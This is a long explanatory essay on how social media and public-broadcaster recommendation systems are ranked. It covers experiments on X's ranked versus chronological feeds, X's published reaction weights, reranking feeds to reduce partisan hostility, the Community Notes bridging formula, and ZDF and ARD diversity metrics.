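The ranked feed showed people angrier political tweets than a time-ordered feed would have, and they wanted those tweets less. Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so engagement was a poor proxy for what people said they wanted from political tweets. It was a better proxy for tweets overall, since users slightly preferred the ranked selection. That selection also made them feel a little happier, as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious.

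Participants' politics could have affected their judgement of what counts as hostile, so the researchers also had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, answer the same questions about the tweets. The results were similar.

The researchers also built a third feed, based on stated preferences. For each of the roughly twenty tweets they rated, participants had said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, answering "yes", "no" or "indifferent". The researchers scored these answers 1, −1 and 0 and kept each person's ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed.

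But almost all of the improvement in civility came from removing tweets by the other side. A Democrat's feed, for example, had fewer Republican attacks on Democrats but about as many Democratic attacks on Republicans as before. Readers' feelings towards the two sides did not differ significantly between the stated-preference feed and the engagement feed. A company could therefore call the stated-preference feed a success if its goal was to satisfy users, but not if it wanted them to think less badly of their opponents.

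Earlier research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues found nearly the opposite for race and religion. Ranking by engagement favoured people's own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced the effect. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be more deliberate. If so, ranking by survey answers will not correct for it, because people will still ask for posts from their own side when they stop to think.

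Because the rule gave tweets only three possible scores, many tied, and the researchers tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. It also left stated preference unchanged, because tied tweets had the same score.

These results come from a tiny pool of tweets, about half of which were selected by the engagement ranking. Users might welcome polite posts from the other political side if the pool contained more of them. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many.

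### Turning the ranking on and off

In the summer of 2023, X users could switch between the ranked and chronological feeds by choosing a tab, so researchers could run an experiment without the company's help. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid American users to stay on a randomly chosen feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Before the study, 76% had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning ranking on for chronological users and off for ranked-feed users.

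Turning it on raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved political opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as inflation, immigration and crime
- 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
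- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky

Turning ranking off had no detectable effect on opinions. Engagement fell by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not quite statistically significant.

The researchers also compared the first 100 posts in each feed for several hundred participants. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts barely differed, at 33.0% and 32.0%. The feeds differed more in who wrote the posts. News organisations wrote 11.3% of posts in the ranked feed and 26.7% in the chronological one, while political activists wrote 27.3% and 21.5%.

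People who switched to the ranked feed also began to follow more conservative accounts, especially activists, but ranking had no significant effect on how many liberal accounts they followed. This helps explain why turning the ranking off had so little effect. Someone who finds an activist through the ranked feed and follows them will still see their posts after switching to the chronological feed. By the end of the study, people who had switched to ranking had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had not.

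That finding makes it harder to treat time order as a neutral baseline. Milli and colleagues collected chronological tweets from accounts that people may have discovered through ranking, so their study probably missed part of ranking's effect. Twitter's 2016 holdout largely avoided this problem. The finding may also explain why turning off ranking on Facebook and Instagram left political attitudes unchanged in an earlier experiment.

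The evidence on opinions is good but not overwhelming. It rests on the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and several of the individual results only just reach statistical significance. The combined index of opinions is more convincing, with an effect of 0.12 standard deviations (p = 0.004). People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently to ranking than other users do. The researchers found similar results after adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but could not adjust for personality. The shift seems to have occurred among Republicans and independents but not Democrats, although the sample was too small to be sure.

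Turning ranking on did not change affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. The estimated effect on an index combining affective polarisation with partisanship was −0.004 standard deviations. Milli and colleagues had found that individual tweets from the ranked feed made readers feel worse about the other side. Those reactions may fade quickly, or seven weeks may be too short for them to add up to a change in how people feel about a party. But experiments that re-ranked feeds with a browser extension, including *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), have reduced affective polarisation slightly.

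### The code that Twitter published in 2023

In March 2023, between these two academic studies, Twitter published much of the code behind its For You feed. It held back the training data and the model weights, which are the numbers inside the neural network that predicts reactions, Social Media Today reported. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found in a readme file the separate weights that the company attaches to each predicted reaction. A reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author responded to counted as much as 75, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Twitter later changed the file and put a reply at 13.5, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*.

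Even careful readers could misunderstand the weights. A commentary quoted in mjtsai's *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* gives quite different weights of 30 for a like, 20 for a retweet and 1 for a reply, and concludes that replies hardly matter. Anyone trying to check the feed had to work out first which numbers determined the final order.

The released code contained terms that outsiders could find and question, including "author_is_elon", "author_is_republican" and "author_is_democrat". Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted by the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, thought the earlier code revealed a preference for Musk's posts. The names alone do not establish that, because engineers can also use such labels to measure how a change affects different groups.

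Meanwhile, the feed was becoming harder to study. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that Musk's Twitter had fired its algorithmic transparency team and nearly ended research through the API, which Milli and colleagues had used weeks earlier. The EU later fined X, partly for restricting researchers' access to data. The institute also argued that data matters much more than code, since two algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets.

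The published code also soon fell out of date. A commenter in mxstbr's forum thread *Source code for the X recommendation algorithm* pointed out that the repository went more than two years between updates.

### What the learned model replaced

X published a rebuilt system in January 2026, and Musk promised monthly code updates with notes explaining the changes, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The company said it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature". Such a feature is a piece of information that engineers choose to give a model, such as the kind of account a post comes from. The 2023 system used hundreds of these features, according to helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*.

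As Wiedemann warned, any bias may now lie in what the transformer has learned, without any line of code that names the favoured authors. To find it, an outsider would need the trained model and realistic user histories to test it with. In May 2026 X supplied a small two-layer model, which is enough to run the code but not to reproduce the full system's predictions. The company still left out the weights on each reaction. Researchers told Engadget that the January release did not offer the kind of transparency they would need to understand X (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026).

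However, the learned model did not replace the hand-set weights. Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that the company finally published these weights, along with the code that filters posts, on 13 August 2026. *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) lists the new values.

| Predicted reaction | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
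| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Visit to the author's profile | 12 | 0 |
| Report | about −369 | −234 |

The largest positive weight in August was 20, for copying a link to the post. A reply to an original post also counted for 20 if the post's author and the reader followed each other.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a detailed reading of the code, explains that the weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will react, not the number of people who have already reacted. People soon missed this distinction, dividing the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and announcing that one report cancels 468 likes. Suppose a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post, a 0.1% chance of copying its link and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. The like adds 0.025 to the score, the link adds 0.020, and the report subtracts 0.023. The three affect the score about equally, even though their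 weights are very different.

According to comments in the code, X set the weights partly to allow for how common each reaction is. A weight of 20 may therefore mean that X values a reaction highly or only that the reaction is rare. To work out what X is rewarding, an outsider would need to know how common each reaction is.

The published rules that X applies after the sum are easier to interpret, and several limit how it distributes attention among authors. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75% of their score. An author's second post in the same batch keeps 62.5%, and later ones keep less, with a minimum of 25%. X can also move one little-seen post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers up to about fifteenth place. Another rule removes certain posts from recommendations because of Brazilian electoral law, and a comment in the code quotes the statute.

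### What outsiders can now check

Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said people would be "fairly shocked" by how much the company was releasing, as quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X also gave users who had posted at least ten times in the past month a file showing whether its systems had labeled their accounts or posts. The file could help someone who suspects X is hiding their posts, though they have to trust that it is complete.

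Regular releases also let outsiders follow changes to the objective. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, tracked the weight on marking a post "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December. The weight on a like also rose, to 0.708, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of 86 likes to 79, although Mick describes it as harsher. It did become harsher relative to a reply between people who follow each other, because the weight on such a reply stayed at 20.

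The December code also tries to limit gaming. X labels posts that seem to fish for replies, and according to its description of the label, predicted replies to such a post no longer count towards its score. Mick could not confirm that this rule was in force, because the final switch controlling it is not public. Another rule, which X has written but left switched off, would cut the scores of strangers' posts by 70% if they draw unusually many reposts for their number of likes, which X treats as a sign of "negativity".

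One hidden switch can thus determine whether a published rule has any effect. In July 2026 Musk promised to open the entire codebase after a security review and to let outside reviewers check that the live system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Hutchinson (2026) noted in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short, which is reason for caution. The August release covered the feed and its filters, and the report on Slashdot mentions no outside check of the live system.

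Even a perfect match would leave the political effects unmeasured. The 2023 formula gave no points for anger or for conservative views, yet the ranked feed contained more of both than the chronological one. Researchers discovered this by recording what people saw under each feed. To find out whether the current system still does this, a reviewer would need similar records and preferably a new holdout. The August code can withhold a fixed share of posts from particular viewers for experiments, but the default share is zero.

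## Reranking feeds to reduce partisan hostility

Researchers usually measure affective polarisation with a "feeling thermometer". People rate how warmly they feel towards each party's voters, from 0 to 100, and researchers subtract the rating for the other side from the rating for each person's own side. In the United States this gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year for four decades. Hostile posts may contribute to it, and ranking affects how many of them people see, so several teams have tested whether changing the feed would narrow the gap.

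### The 2020 experiments on Facebook

In the largest early tests, academics worked with Meta to change what some users saw around the 2020 US election. Guess and colleagues showed users fewer reshared posts, and Nyhan and colleagues demoted posts from politically like-minded sources. According to Stray and colleagues, neither these changes nor a return to chronological order had a detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes.

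These experiments changed how posts spread or which sources they came from, but did not select posts by content. A like-minded source can publish both calm reports and vicious attacks, and showing fewer of its posts removes some of each. The null results therefore leave open whether removing only the attacks would help.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested feed reranking on X in the summer of 2024, without the company's help. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that re-ordered their For You feed before it appeared on screen. The researchers reported the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), and *Science* published the final version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

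A large language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility or antidemocratic attitudes:

- animosity towards the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to bipartisanship
- social distrust
- social distance from the other side
- biased judgement of politicised facts

A post with at least four signs counted as hostile. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

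After three days of ordinary use, the extension moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds for a week, which cut their exposure to such posts by 91%. In a parallel experiment with other participants, it inserted hostile posts that matched the reader's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had its own control group.

People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party's supporters than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals nearly reach zero, so neither result would be very convincing alone, but chance would rarely produce opposite effects of similar size from opposite treatments of separate groups. Two-thirds of the participants were Democrats, though the effect did not differ detectably between the parties.

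In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness. Those differences had disappeared by the final survey, a day after the experiment. The change in warmth remained, but nobody measured whether it lasted longer.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement and suggest that any effect would be small, but their data are too imprecise to reassure a company. In the reduced-exposure experiment, people reshared 0.74% of posts in the control group and 0.46% in the treated group. If that difference is real, the treatment cut resharing by more than a third. A better reason for optimism is that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones, so a feed might replace hostile posts with moderate ones and lose little engagement.

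### How Community Notes finds agreement across a divide

A platform can look for posts that people on opposing sides approve of, rather than define which posts are bad. The best-documented use of this approach, called bridging, is Community Notes on X, which began as Twitter's Birdwatch in 2021. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and a formula determines which ones everybody sees.

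Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, who developed the formula at Twitter, predict the rating that user $u$ will give note $n$ on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful):

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to call notes helpful and $i_u$ is this rater's leniency. The positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints are $f_u$ and $f_n$. Their product is positive when both lie on the same side and negative when they lie on opposite sides. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness after adjusting for viewpoint and leniency. X publishes a note if $i_n$ is at least 0.40. The system infers raters' positions from how they rate and never asks for their politics.

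Suppose $\mu$ is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters at +1 who find it helpful | 81 of 90 (90%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Raters at −1 who find it helpful | 1 of 10 (10%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| All raters who find it helpful | 82% | 70% |
| Viewpoint of the note, $f_n$ | 0.4 | 0 |
| General helpfulness, $i_n$ | 0.3 | 0.5 |

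A simple vote would favour A, but only B passes 0.40. The formula attributes much of A's support to shared viewpoint: 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 gives the 90% on one side, and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4 gives the 10% on the other. If another thousand raters at +1 all found A helpful, A's share of the vote would rise to 98%, but its $i_n$ would rise only to about 0.35.

If only one side has rated a note, its approval could reflect either general helpfulness or shared viewpoint. Wojcik and colleagues resolve this with a penalty on large values, which is five times as heavy for $i_n$ as for $f_n$. Suppose 90% of raters at +1 like a note and nobody at −1 has rated it. The two terms must add up to 0.7, and the penalty is smallest when $f_n$ is about 0.58 and $i_n$ is about 0.12. The note stays unpublished until people on the other side like it too.

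The penalty also delays good notes. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that the penalty is now equivalent to giving each note about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. A note whose ratings point to an $i_n$ of 0.50 therefore needs about 36 ratings to reach 0.40. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X also gives each person only one viewpoint number, to avoid overfitting. A note can therefore bridge the main divide among raters and still split them along another.

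Twitter's surveys suggest that the formula finds notes with broader appeal. Compared with simpler ways of choosing, it selected notes that Democrats found about 3 percentage points more helpful and Republicans about 10 points more. Readers of those notes were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet, compared with 22% for notes that at least 84% of raters had called helpful. However, the team had used that same survey to choose its formula, which tends to exaggerate how well the chosen formula works. In a new survey with new notes, the reduction was 26%.

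### Five rules for a feed

A feed needs to rank thousands of posts that nobody has rated for this purpose, so bridging in feeds usually relies on predictions. Stray and colleagues held a competition for ranking rules, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and tested three winners along with two rules of their own. Their browser extension sent the posts at the top of each participant's feed to a server, which re-ordered, replaced or added posts and returned the result after half a second. The control group's posts also went through the server but were returned unchanged, so both groups had the same delay.

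The experiment ran on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. It included 9,386 American adults who kept the extension installed for at least a week.

| Rule | People | Change to the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | 1,312 | Moves constructive posts and comments up |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | 1,400 | Also moves insulting or outrage-inducing ones down |
| Challenging Stereotypes | 1,391 | Replaces the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy political stereotypes |
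| Diverse Approval | 1,433 | Replaces political and social posts with ones likely to interest both parties |
| Add News | 1,444 | Adds posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed |

The first two rules used Perspective, a text-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw had trained a language model on human ratings of about 12,000 online comments, so that it could estimate whether a text shows a given quality. *Uprank Bridging* averages six scores: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. The version that also demotes toxic posts ranks by

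$$S = B - \tfrac{1}{2}P - \tfrac{1}{2}T$$

where $B$ is the same average, $P$ combines scores for fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation, and $T$ averages toxicity, identity attacks, insults and threats. This is a weighted sum like X's, with features of the text in place of predicted reactions.

The *Challenging Stereotypes* rule used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify ideologically surprising posts, such as one about Texas producing more solar energy than California, and to filter out posts that were conspiratorial, very pessimistic or strongly partisan. The rule alternated between liberal and conservative posts. It also used each person's survey answers to find posts they would probably disagree with from sources they usually agreed with, or the reverse.

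*Diverse Approval* comes closest to Community Notes. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, rated from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging a post would be to an average Democrat and to an average Republican. A post needed at least 3 from both, so one rated 5 and 2 was excluded. The lower of the two ratings set the post's priority. Unlike Community Notes, the rule depended entirely on a model's predictions of what partisans like, and the team did not systematically check those predictions against real people's ratings.

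*Add News* drew a quarter of its posts from left-leaning outlets, a quarter from right-leaning ones and half from moderate ones, regardless of the tone of individual posts. Another language model then matched the posts to the subjects in each person's feed.

### Less polarisation and a slightly worse experience

Taken together, the five rules lowered an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The index combines the thermometer with questions about how comfortable people are having friends in each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap narrowed by about 1.5 points from an average of about 40, but this estimate was just short of significance at the 5% level. People seem to have warmed to the other side and cooled towards their own by similar amounts, though neither shift was significant on its own.

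Results in bold are significant at the 5% level.

| Rule | Polarisation (standard deviations) | User experience (standard deviations) | Facebook (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **−0.22** | **+0.48** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | −0.14 | **+0.36** |
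| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | **−0.51** |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| Pooled, as reported | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | **−0.37** | **−0.20** | **+0.32** |

Only *Add News* and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* reduced polarisation significantly when tested alone. The experiment was too small to show that they worked better than the other three. Surprisingly, *Diverse Approval*, the rule most like Community Notes, had the smallest estimated effect. This may be due more to GPT-4o mini's ratings than to bridging itself.

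The user-experience index combines people's answers about whether they had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, or seen something that hurt them or seemed bad for the world. It fell by 0.038 standard deviations overall, mostly because of *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing, that people may dislike posts that contradict their beliefs, and that inserted posts may have displaced ones people valued. The rules also had no user testing, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*.

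General trust in other people rose slightly. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about the other side's support for violence. *Add News* therefore failed at its main purpose of informing people, although it did as well as any other rule on polarisation.

The pooled figures for time probably cover only the two Perspective rules and leave out the other three, including the one that clearly reduced time on X. They are almost identical to the figures the paper gives elsewhere for the two Perspective rules combined. The five separate estimates for X average only +0.13 minutes, far below the reported +0.32, even though the arms were of similar size.

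Stray and colleagues call the effects on engagement small. The changes were small in minutes, but participants averaged only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit while using the extension. As percentages, the reported changes were about +11% on X, −11% on Reddit and −7% on Facebook, a loss that Facebook would be unlikely to consider minor.

The increase on X still suggests that the company's ranking is inside the trade-off curve, so a different ranking could lower polarisation and raise engagement together. The researchers don't know why X differed from the other two platforms. More time on a platform also doesn't mean that people enjoyed the feed more. *Challenging Stereotypes* increased time on X but worsened people's reported experience across the three platforms.

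### How far to trust a small effect

The 95% confidence interval for the pooled effect on polarisation runs from about −0.05 to just below zero, so the rules may have had twice the reported effect or almost none. Stray and colleagues committed to pooling before the experiment, so they did not choose it in response to a weak result. But the pooled result shows only that a set of well-informed changes reduced polarisation on average, and a company has to choose one rule.

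The evidence on single rules is weaker. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions* said beforehand that the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations for each rule. The two significant effects were less than half that size. Small effects that just reach significance often shrink in replications. Jigsaw also helped fund the tests of the two rules that used its classifiers, and one of those rules had a significant effect.

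The number of survey respondents fell from 16,823 at the start to 5,700 before the election and 3,739 before the inauguration. Response rates for the later surveys were similar across feeds, so dropout probably did not create a false difference between them. The results may still not apply to people like those who dropped out.

The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on phones. Participants therefore saw their usual feeds for part of the day, which would weaken any effect. They were also unusual in doing at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer. About 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, although the estimated effect on polarisation was nearly the same for Democrats and everyone else.

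Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points with the 2.1 points that Piccardi and colleagues found, and see the beginnings of a replicable result. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the first is a change in the gap between feelings towards the two parties and the second is a change in warmth towards the other party alone. Both experiments found effects in the same direction, and both changed the feed according to the content of posts. Together they provide fairly good evidence that ranking affects partisan feeling a little. They provide much less evidence about how long the effect would last after a feed returned to normal.

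Running such a test without a platform's help is also expensive. The researchers contacted over 250,000 people and spent more than $400,000 to recruit their sample. A platform could run the same comparison on its own users, including those on phones, for far less.

### Changing the whole platform

Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a reranking rule for everyone, for three reasons. First, the rule would reach people's phones. Second, less polarised users would like and share fewer polarising posts, so their friends would see fewer too. Third, politicians, journalists and other creators would have a reason to write more constructively.

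The argument about creators is plausible, because publishers and political parties told Facebook they had adapted to its 2018 ranking weights, but nobody has tested it. An experiment on a few thousand people's feeds gives creators no reason to change what they post.

But creators could also learn to satisfy the classifier without becoming more constructive. For example, a party could open an attack with a personal story and a few respectful phrases. A compassion score therefore has to be accurate and also "strategy-robust", a term Milli, Pierson and Garg used for ranking weights. Six months of posts by people who did not know about the rule cannot show whether the score is strategy-robust. The platform-wide effect might be larger than 0.027 standard deviations, or it might fade as creators adapted.

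### The objection that this is a political aim

A person may dislike the other party's voters for reasons that seem good to them, such as the policies those voters support on abortion or immigration. A company that tries to soften this dislike is taking a position on how citizens ought to regard each other. The details of the rules also involve political judgements. Piccardi and colleagues count opposition to bipartisanship as one of their eight signs, though some voters sincerely believe that their party should not compromise. The Perspective rule subtracts points for moral outrage, so it would lower the scores of many posts that protest against a real injustice.

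Stray and colleagues accept that their work raises serious ethical and political questions, but they see disagreement as a normal part of democracy and want to make conflict constructive, not remove it or impose consensus. They say they target affective polarisation because it can increase intolerance, weaken support for democratic norms and lead to violence. They acknowledge that other scholars have found little evidence linking it to undemocratic attitudes or violence. Their own experiment lowered polarisation without changing support for partisan violence.

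The distinction between disagreement and hostility is sound, but it only partly answers the objection, because a feeling thermometer doesn't distinguish prejudice from considered judgement. A stronger reply is that the existing feed also has political effects, as Gauthier and colleagues found on X, so keeping it is a choice too. This justifies looking for a better ranking rule, but not applying one without telling users. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience, so most users might never know that a platform had made such a change.

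Letting people choose avoids much of this difficulty. In Stanford's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025), Michael Bernstein, the senior researcher on Piccardi's team, presents the method as a way to give users power over their feeds. Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, already lets outside developers offer feeds. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that one of these, MySky, gives weight to constructive posts and had more than 60,000 users by the end of August 2026. Its developers accept that a post can be constructive without being polite, even if it expresses anger or strong disagreement.

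However, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's organisers expected most people not to use such controls, so they tested rules that could serve as defaults. People who seek out a constructive feed may also be less hostile to begin with, and someone would still have to choose how to rank posts for everyone else.

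## Public broadcasters that rank for diversity

A public broadcaster has less freedom than a social media company to decide what its rankings are for, because the law gives it a public mandate. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inform, educate, entertain... and recommend* (2022) contrasts private firms, which try to maximise engagement and time spent, with public broadcasters, which have a legal duty to pursue values such as universality, independence and diversity. Diversity is much harder to quantify than clicks. ZDF, one of Germany's national public broadcasters, has documented in some detail how it tried to quantify diversity.

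### How ZDF turned its remit into metrics

ZDF's remit is to provide education, information, advice and entertainment, with special attention to culture. It must also report impartially and offer a diversity of opinion. In August 2019 ZDF extended this to personalisation, committing to "balanced thematic diversity" across information, education, culture and entertainment, according to bidt's *public service online offerings and internet specific design tools*.

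German law requires public broadcasters to report every two years on the quantity and quality of their services, and to publish the standards they use. *A Compass to Navigate the Audience* (Riemann, 2025) describes the ZDF-Compass, a measurement system that ZDF built mainly in response. ZDF had set itself five goals: to provide high-quality content, help people understand the world, show different ways of life, make room for debate, and benefit the media industry and society. The Compass has four rings. The innermost measures use, chiefly by total viewing time. The second covers quality, including diversity and credibility, and relies largely on viewers' judgements. The third measures whether programmes inform, educate, entertain, give advice or promote culture. The outermost measures whether people accept the fee that funds ZDF.

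Riemann interviewed seven managers involved in the project and concluded that simple usage figures still dominate. ZDF has a good reason to count views, since a documentary can only inform people who watch it. Iordache (2025) found that people working on public broadcasters' video services sometimes describe ranking as a balance between diversity and universality, meaning reaching a broad public. But usage is also the easiest thing to measure, so it can crowd out the other rings even at an organisation that doesn't need advertising revenue.

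The Compass assesses ZDF's programmes. For the rankings on its streaming service, ZDFmediathek, the broadcaster uses a narrower set of "public value" metrics, which Grün (2023), in *Personalization@ZDF*, lists alongside ordinary ones such as clicks:

- coverage: how much of the catalogue the system recommends
- novelty: how often it recommends niche programmes
- diversity: how varied the recommended programmes are
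- serendipity: how often a recommendation falls outside a viewer's known interests

In *Translating the Public Service Media Remit into Metrics and Algorithms* (2022), Grün and Neufeld accept that values are hard to measure directly, so these metrics are proxies too, and they miss a good deal. The remit includes diversity of *opinion*, but ten documentaries on ten subjects could count as diverse yet share one outlook. Grün notes that diversity depends on descriptive data about each programme. A ranking therefore cannot balance viewpoints that nobody has labelled.

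ZDF explains its algorithms, metrics and known weaknesses on a public website. It also writes "model cards", which document the data and methods behind its models. Outsiders can therefore learn what ZDF is trying to achieve, which is more than most platforms offer. However, Grün gives no minimum value for any of the four metrics, and says that their importance varies by use and that the set keeps changing. Without a minimum like the 0.45 floor in the earlier two-post example, outsiders can't determine whether ZDF's rankings are diverse enough to meet its own standard.

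### What variety costs in clicks

By 2023, half of the viewing that began on ZDFmediathek's start page came from automatic recommendations. In one prominent spot, ZDF mixes editors' choices with those of a *bandit*, an algorithm that mostly shows what has worked with similar users but keeps trying other programmes. The automated slots showed 150 different programmes a day and still drew many clicks. Grün also reports that "mechanical diversity", meaning some randomness or a rule that requires different programmes to be included, improved ordinary business measures.

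A later ZDF project supports the same conclusion. *Enhancing Recommendation Quality of the SASRec Model by Mitigating Popularity Bias* (2024) describes changes to the model that picks the next video. The changes made it less likely to recommend already popular programmes, and clicks and viewing time rose.

*Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint* (Hauck, Huber and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on the streaming service of ARD, Germany's largest public broadcaster. For two weeks, 109,318 registered users were randomly assigned to one of five kinds of recommendation. Three were personalised: a simple method that finds programmes watched by the same people, a statistical method called matrix factorisation, and a neural network. The other two were selections from a fixed editors' list and random choices from the catalogue.

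| Recommendations | Click rate | Average share of a video watched | Catalogue covered | Diversity score | From the most popular 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple method | 3.87% | 49.7% | 78.6% | 0.59 | 79.4% |
| Matrix factorisation | 3.60% | 45.3% | 70.4% | 0.62 | 80.8% |
| Neural network | 3.60% | 44.7% | 74.4% | 0.60 | 84.2% |
| Editors' list | 1.20% | 32.7% | 3.6% | 0.64 | 98.0% |
| Random | 0.95% | 36.8% | 100% | 0.71 | 44.5% |

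A little randomness may help, as ZDF found, but completely random recommendations, the extreme case of variety, drew about 75% fewer clicks than the simple method.

Engagement and public value did not generally conflict among the personalised methods. The simple method covered the most of the catalogue and relied least on hits, and people watched significantly more of what it recommended, although the three click rates did not differ significantly. Its diversity score was the lowest, but only slightly. None of these methods was designed to increase variety, so the test cannot show how much a deliberate diversity rule would reduce engagement. The editors' list did poorly partly because ARD left it unchanged for two weeks, which a working editor would not do.

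The neural network had looked best when ARD tested the three methods on past data. Estimates of what is lost by ranking for diversity therefore deserve some suspicion when they come only from old logs, as many in the research literature do.

Two weeks is also too short to show whether variety lasts. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (*On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*) simulated repeated rounds of film, music and shopping recommendations and found that well-configured re-ranking can have a lasting effect. But their simulated users pick at random from the list. Real people can ignore the unfamiliar items or leave, which would be a broadcaster's main worry.

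News may be a harder case than video. Most visitors to a news site are not logged in, and many arrive from a search engine and leave after one article, so the site has little data on what they have already read. When Stray and colleagues added news to social media feeds, people reported a worse experience.

### Diversity for which democracy?

Coverage and serendipity would make sense for a music service too, but news diversity also matters because citizens need news to take part in politics. Helberger (2019) argues in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* that the right kind of diversity therefore depends on what one thinks citizens are supposed to do, and sets out four answers.

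Suppose a reader mostly follows football while parliament is debating rent control. On the *liberal* model, citizens need to know enough to vote and are otherwise free to read what they like. A liberal recommender would show this reader football and make major political issues more prominent near an election. It would protect readers' privacy, let them change the settings and avoid nudging them. Popular opinions could get more space than unpopular ones, as long as nobody deliberately excluded any.

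In the *participatory* model, citizens should be active and put the common good first. Its recommender would recommend coverage of the rent debate whether or not the reader had shown interest, represent the main political views in proportion to their weight in society, and add background at a suitable level. The writing could be emotional if that got people involved.

In the *deliberative* model, people form their opinions by weighing reasons against each other. The recommender would give competing arguments equal space and prefer a calm tone. It would also use personalisation to show readers arguments they had not yet met, although critics often blame personalisation for keeping people among the like-minded. A *critical* recommender would prioritise people whom the news usually ignores, perhaps tenants facing eviction, and would welcome anger and provocation.

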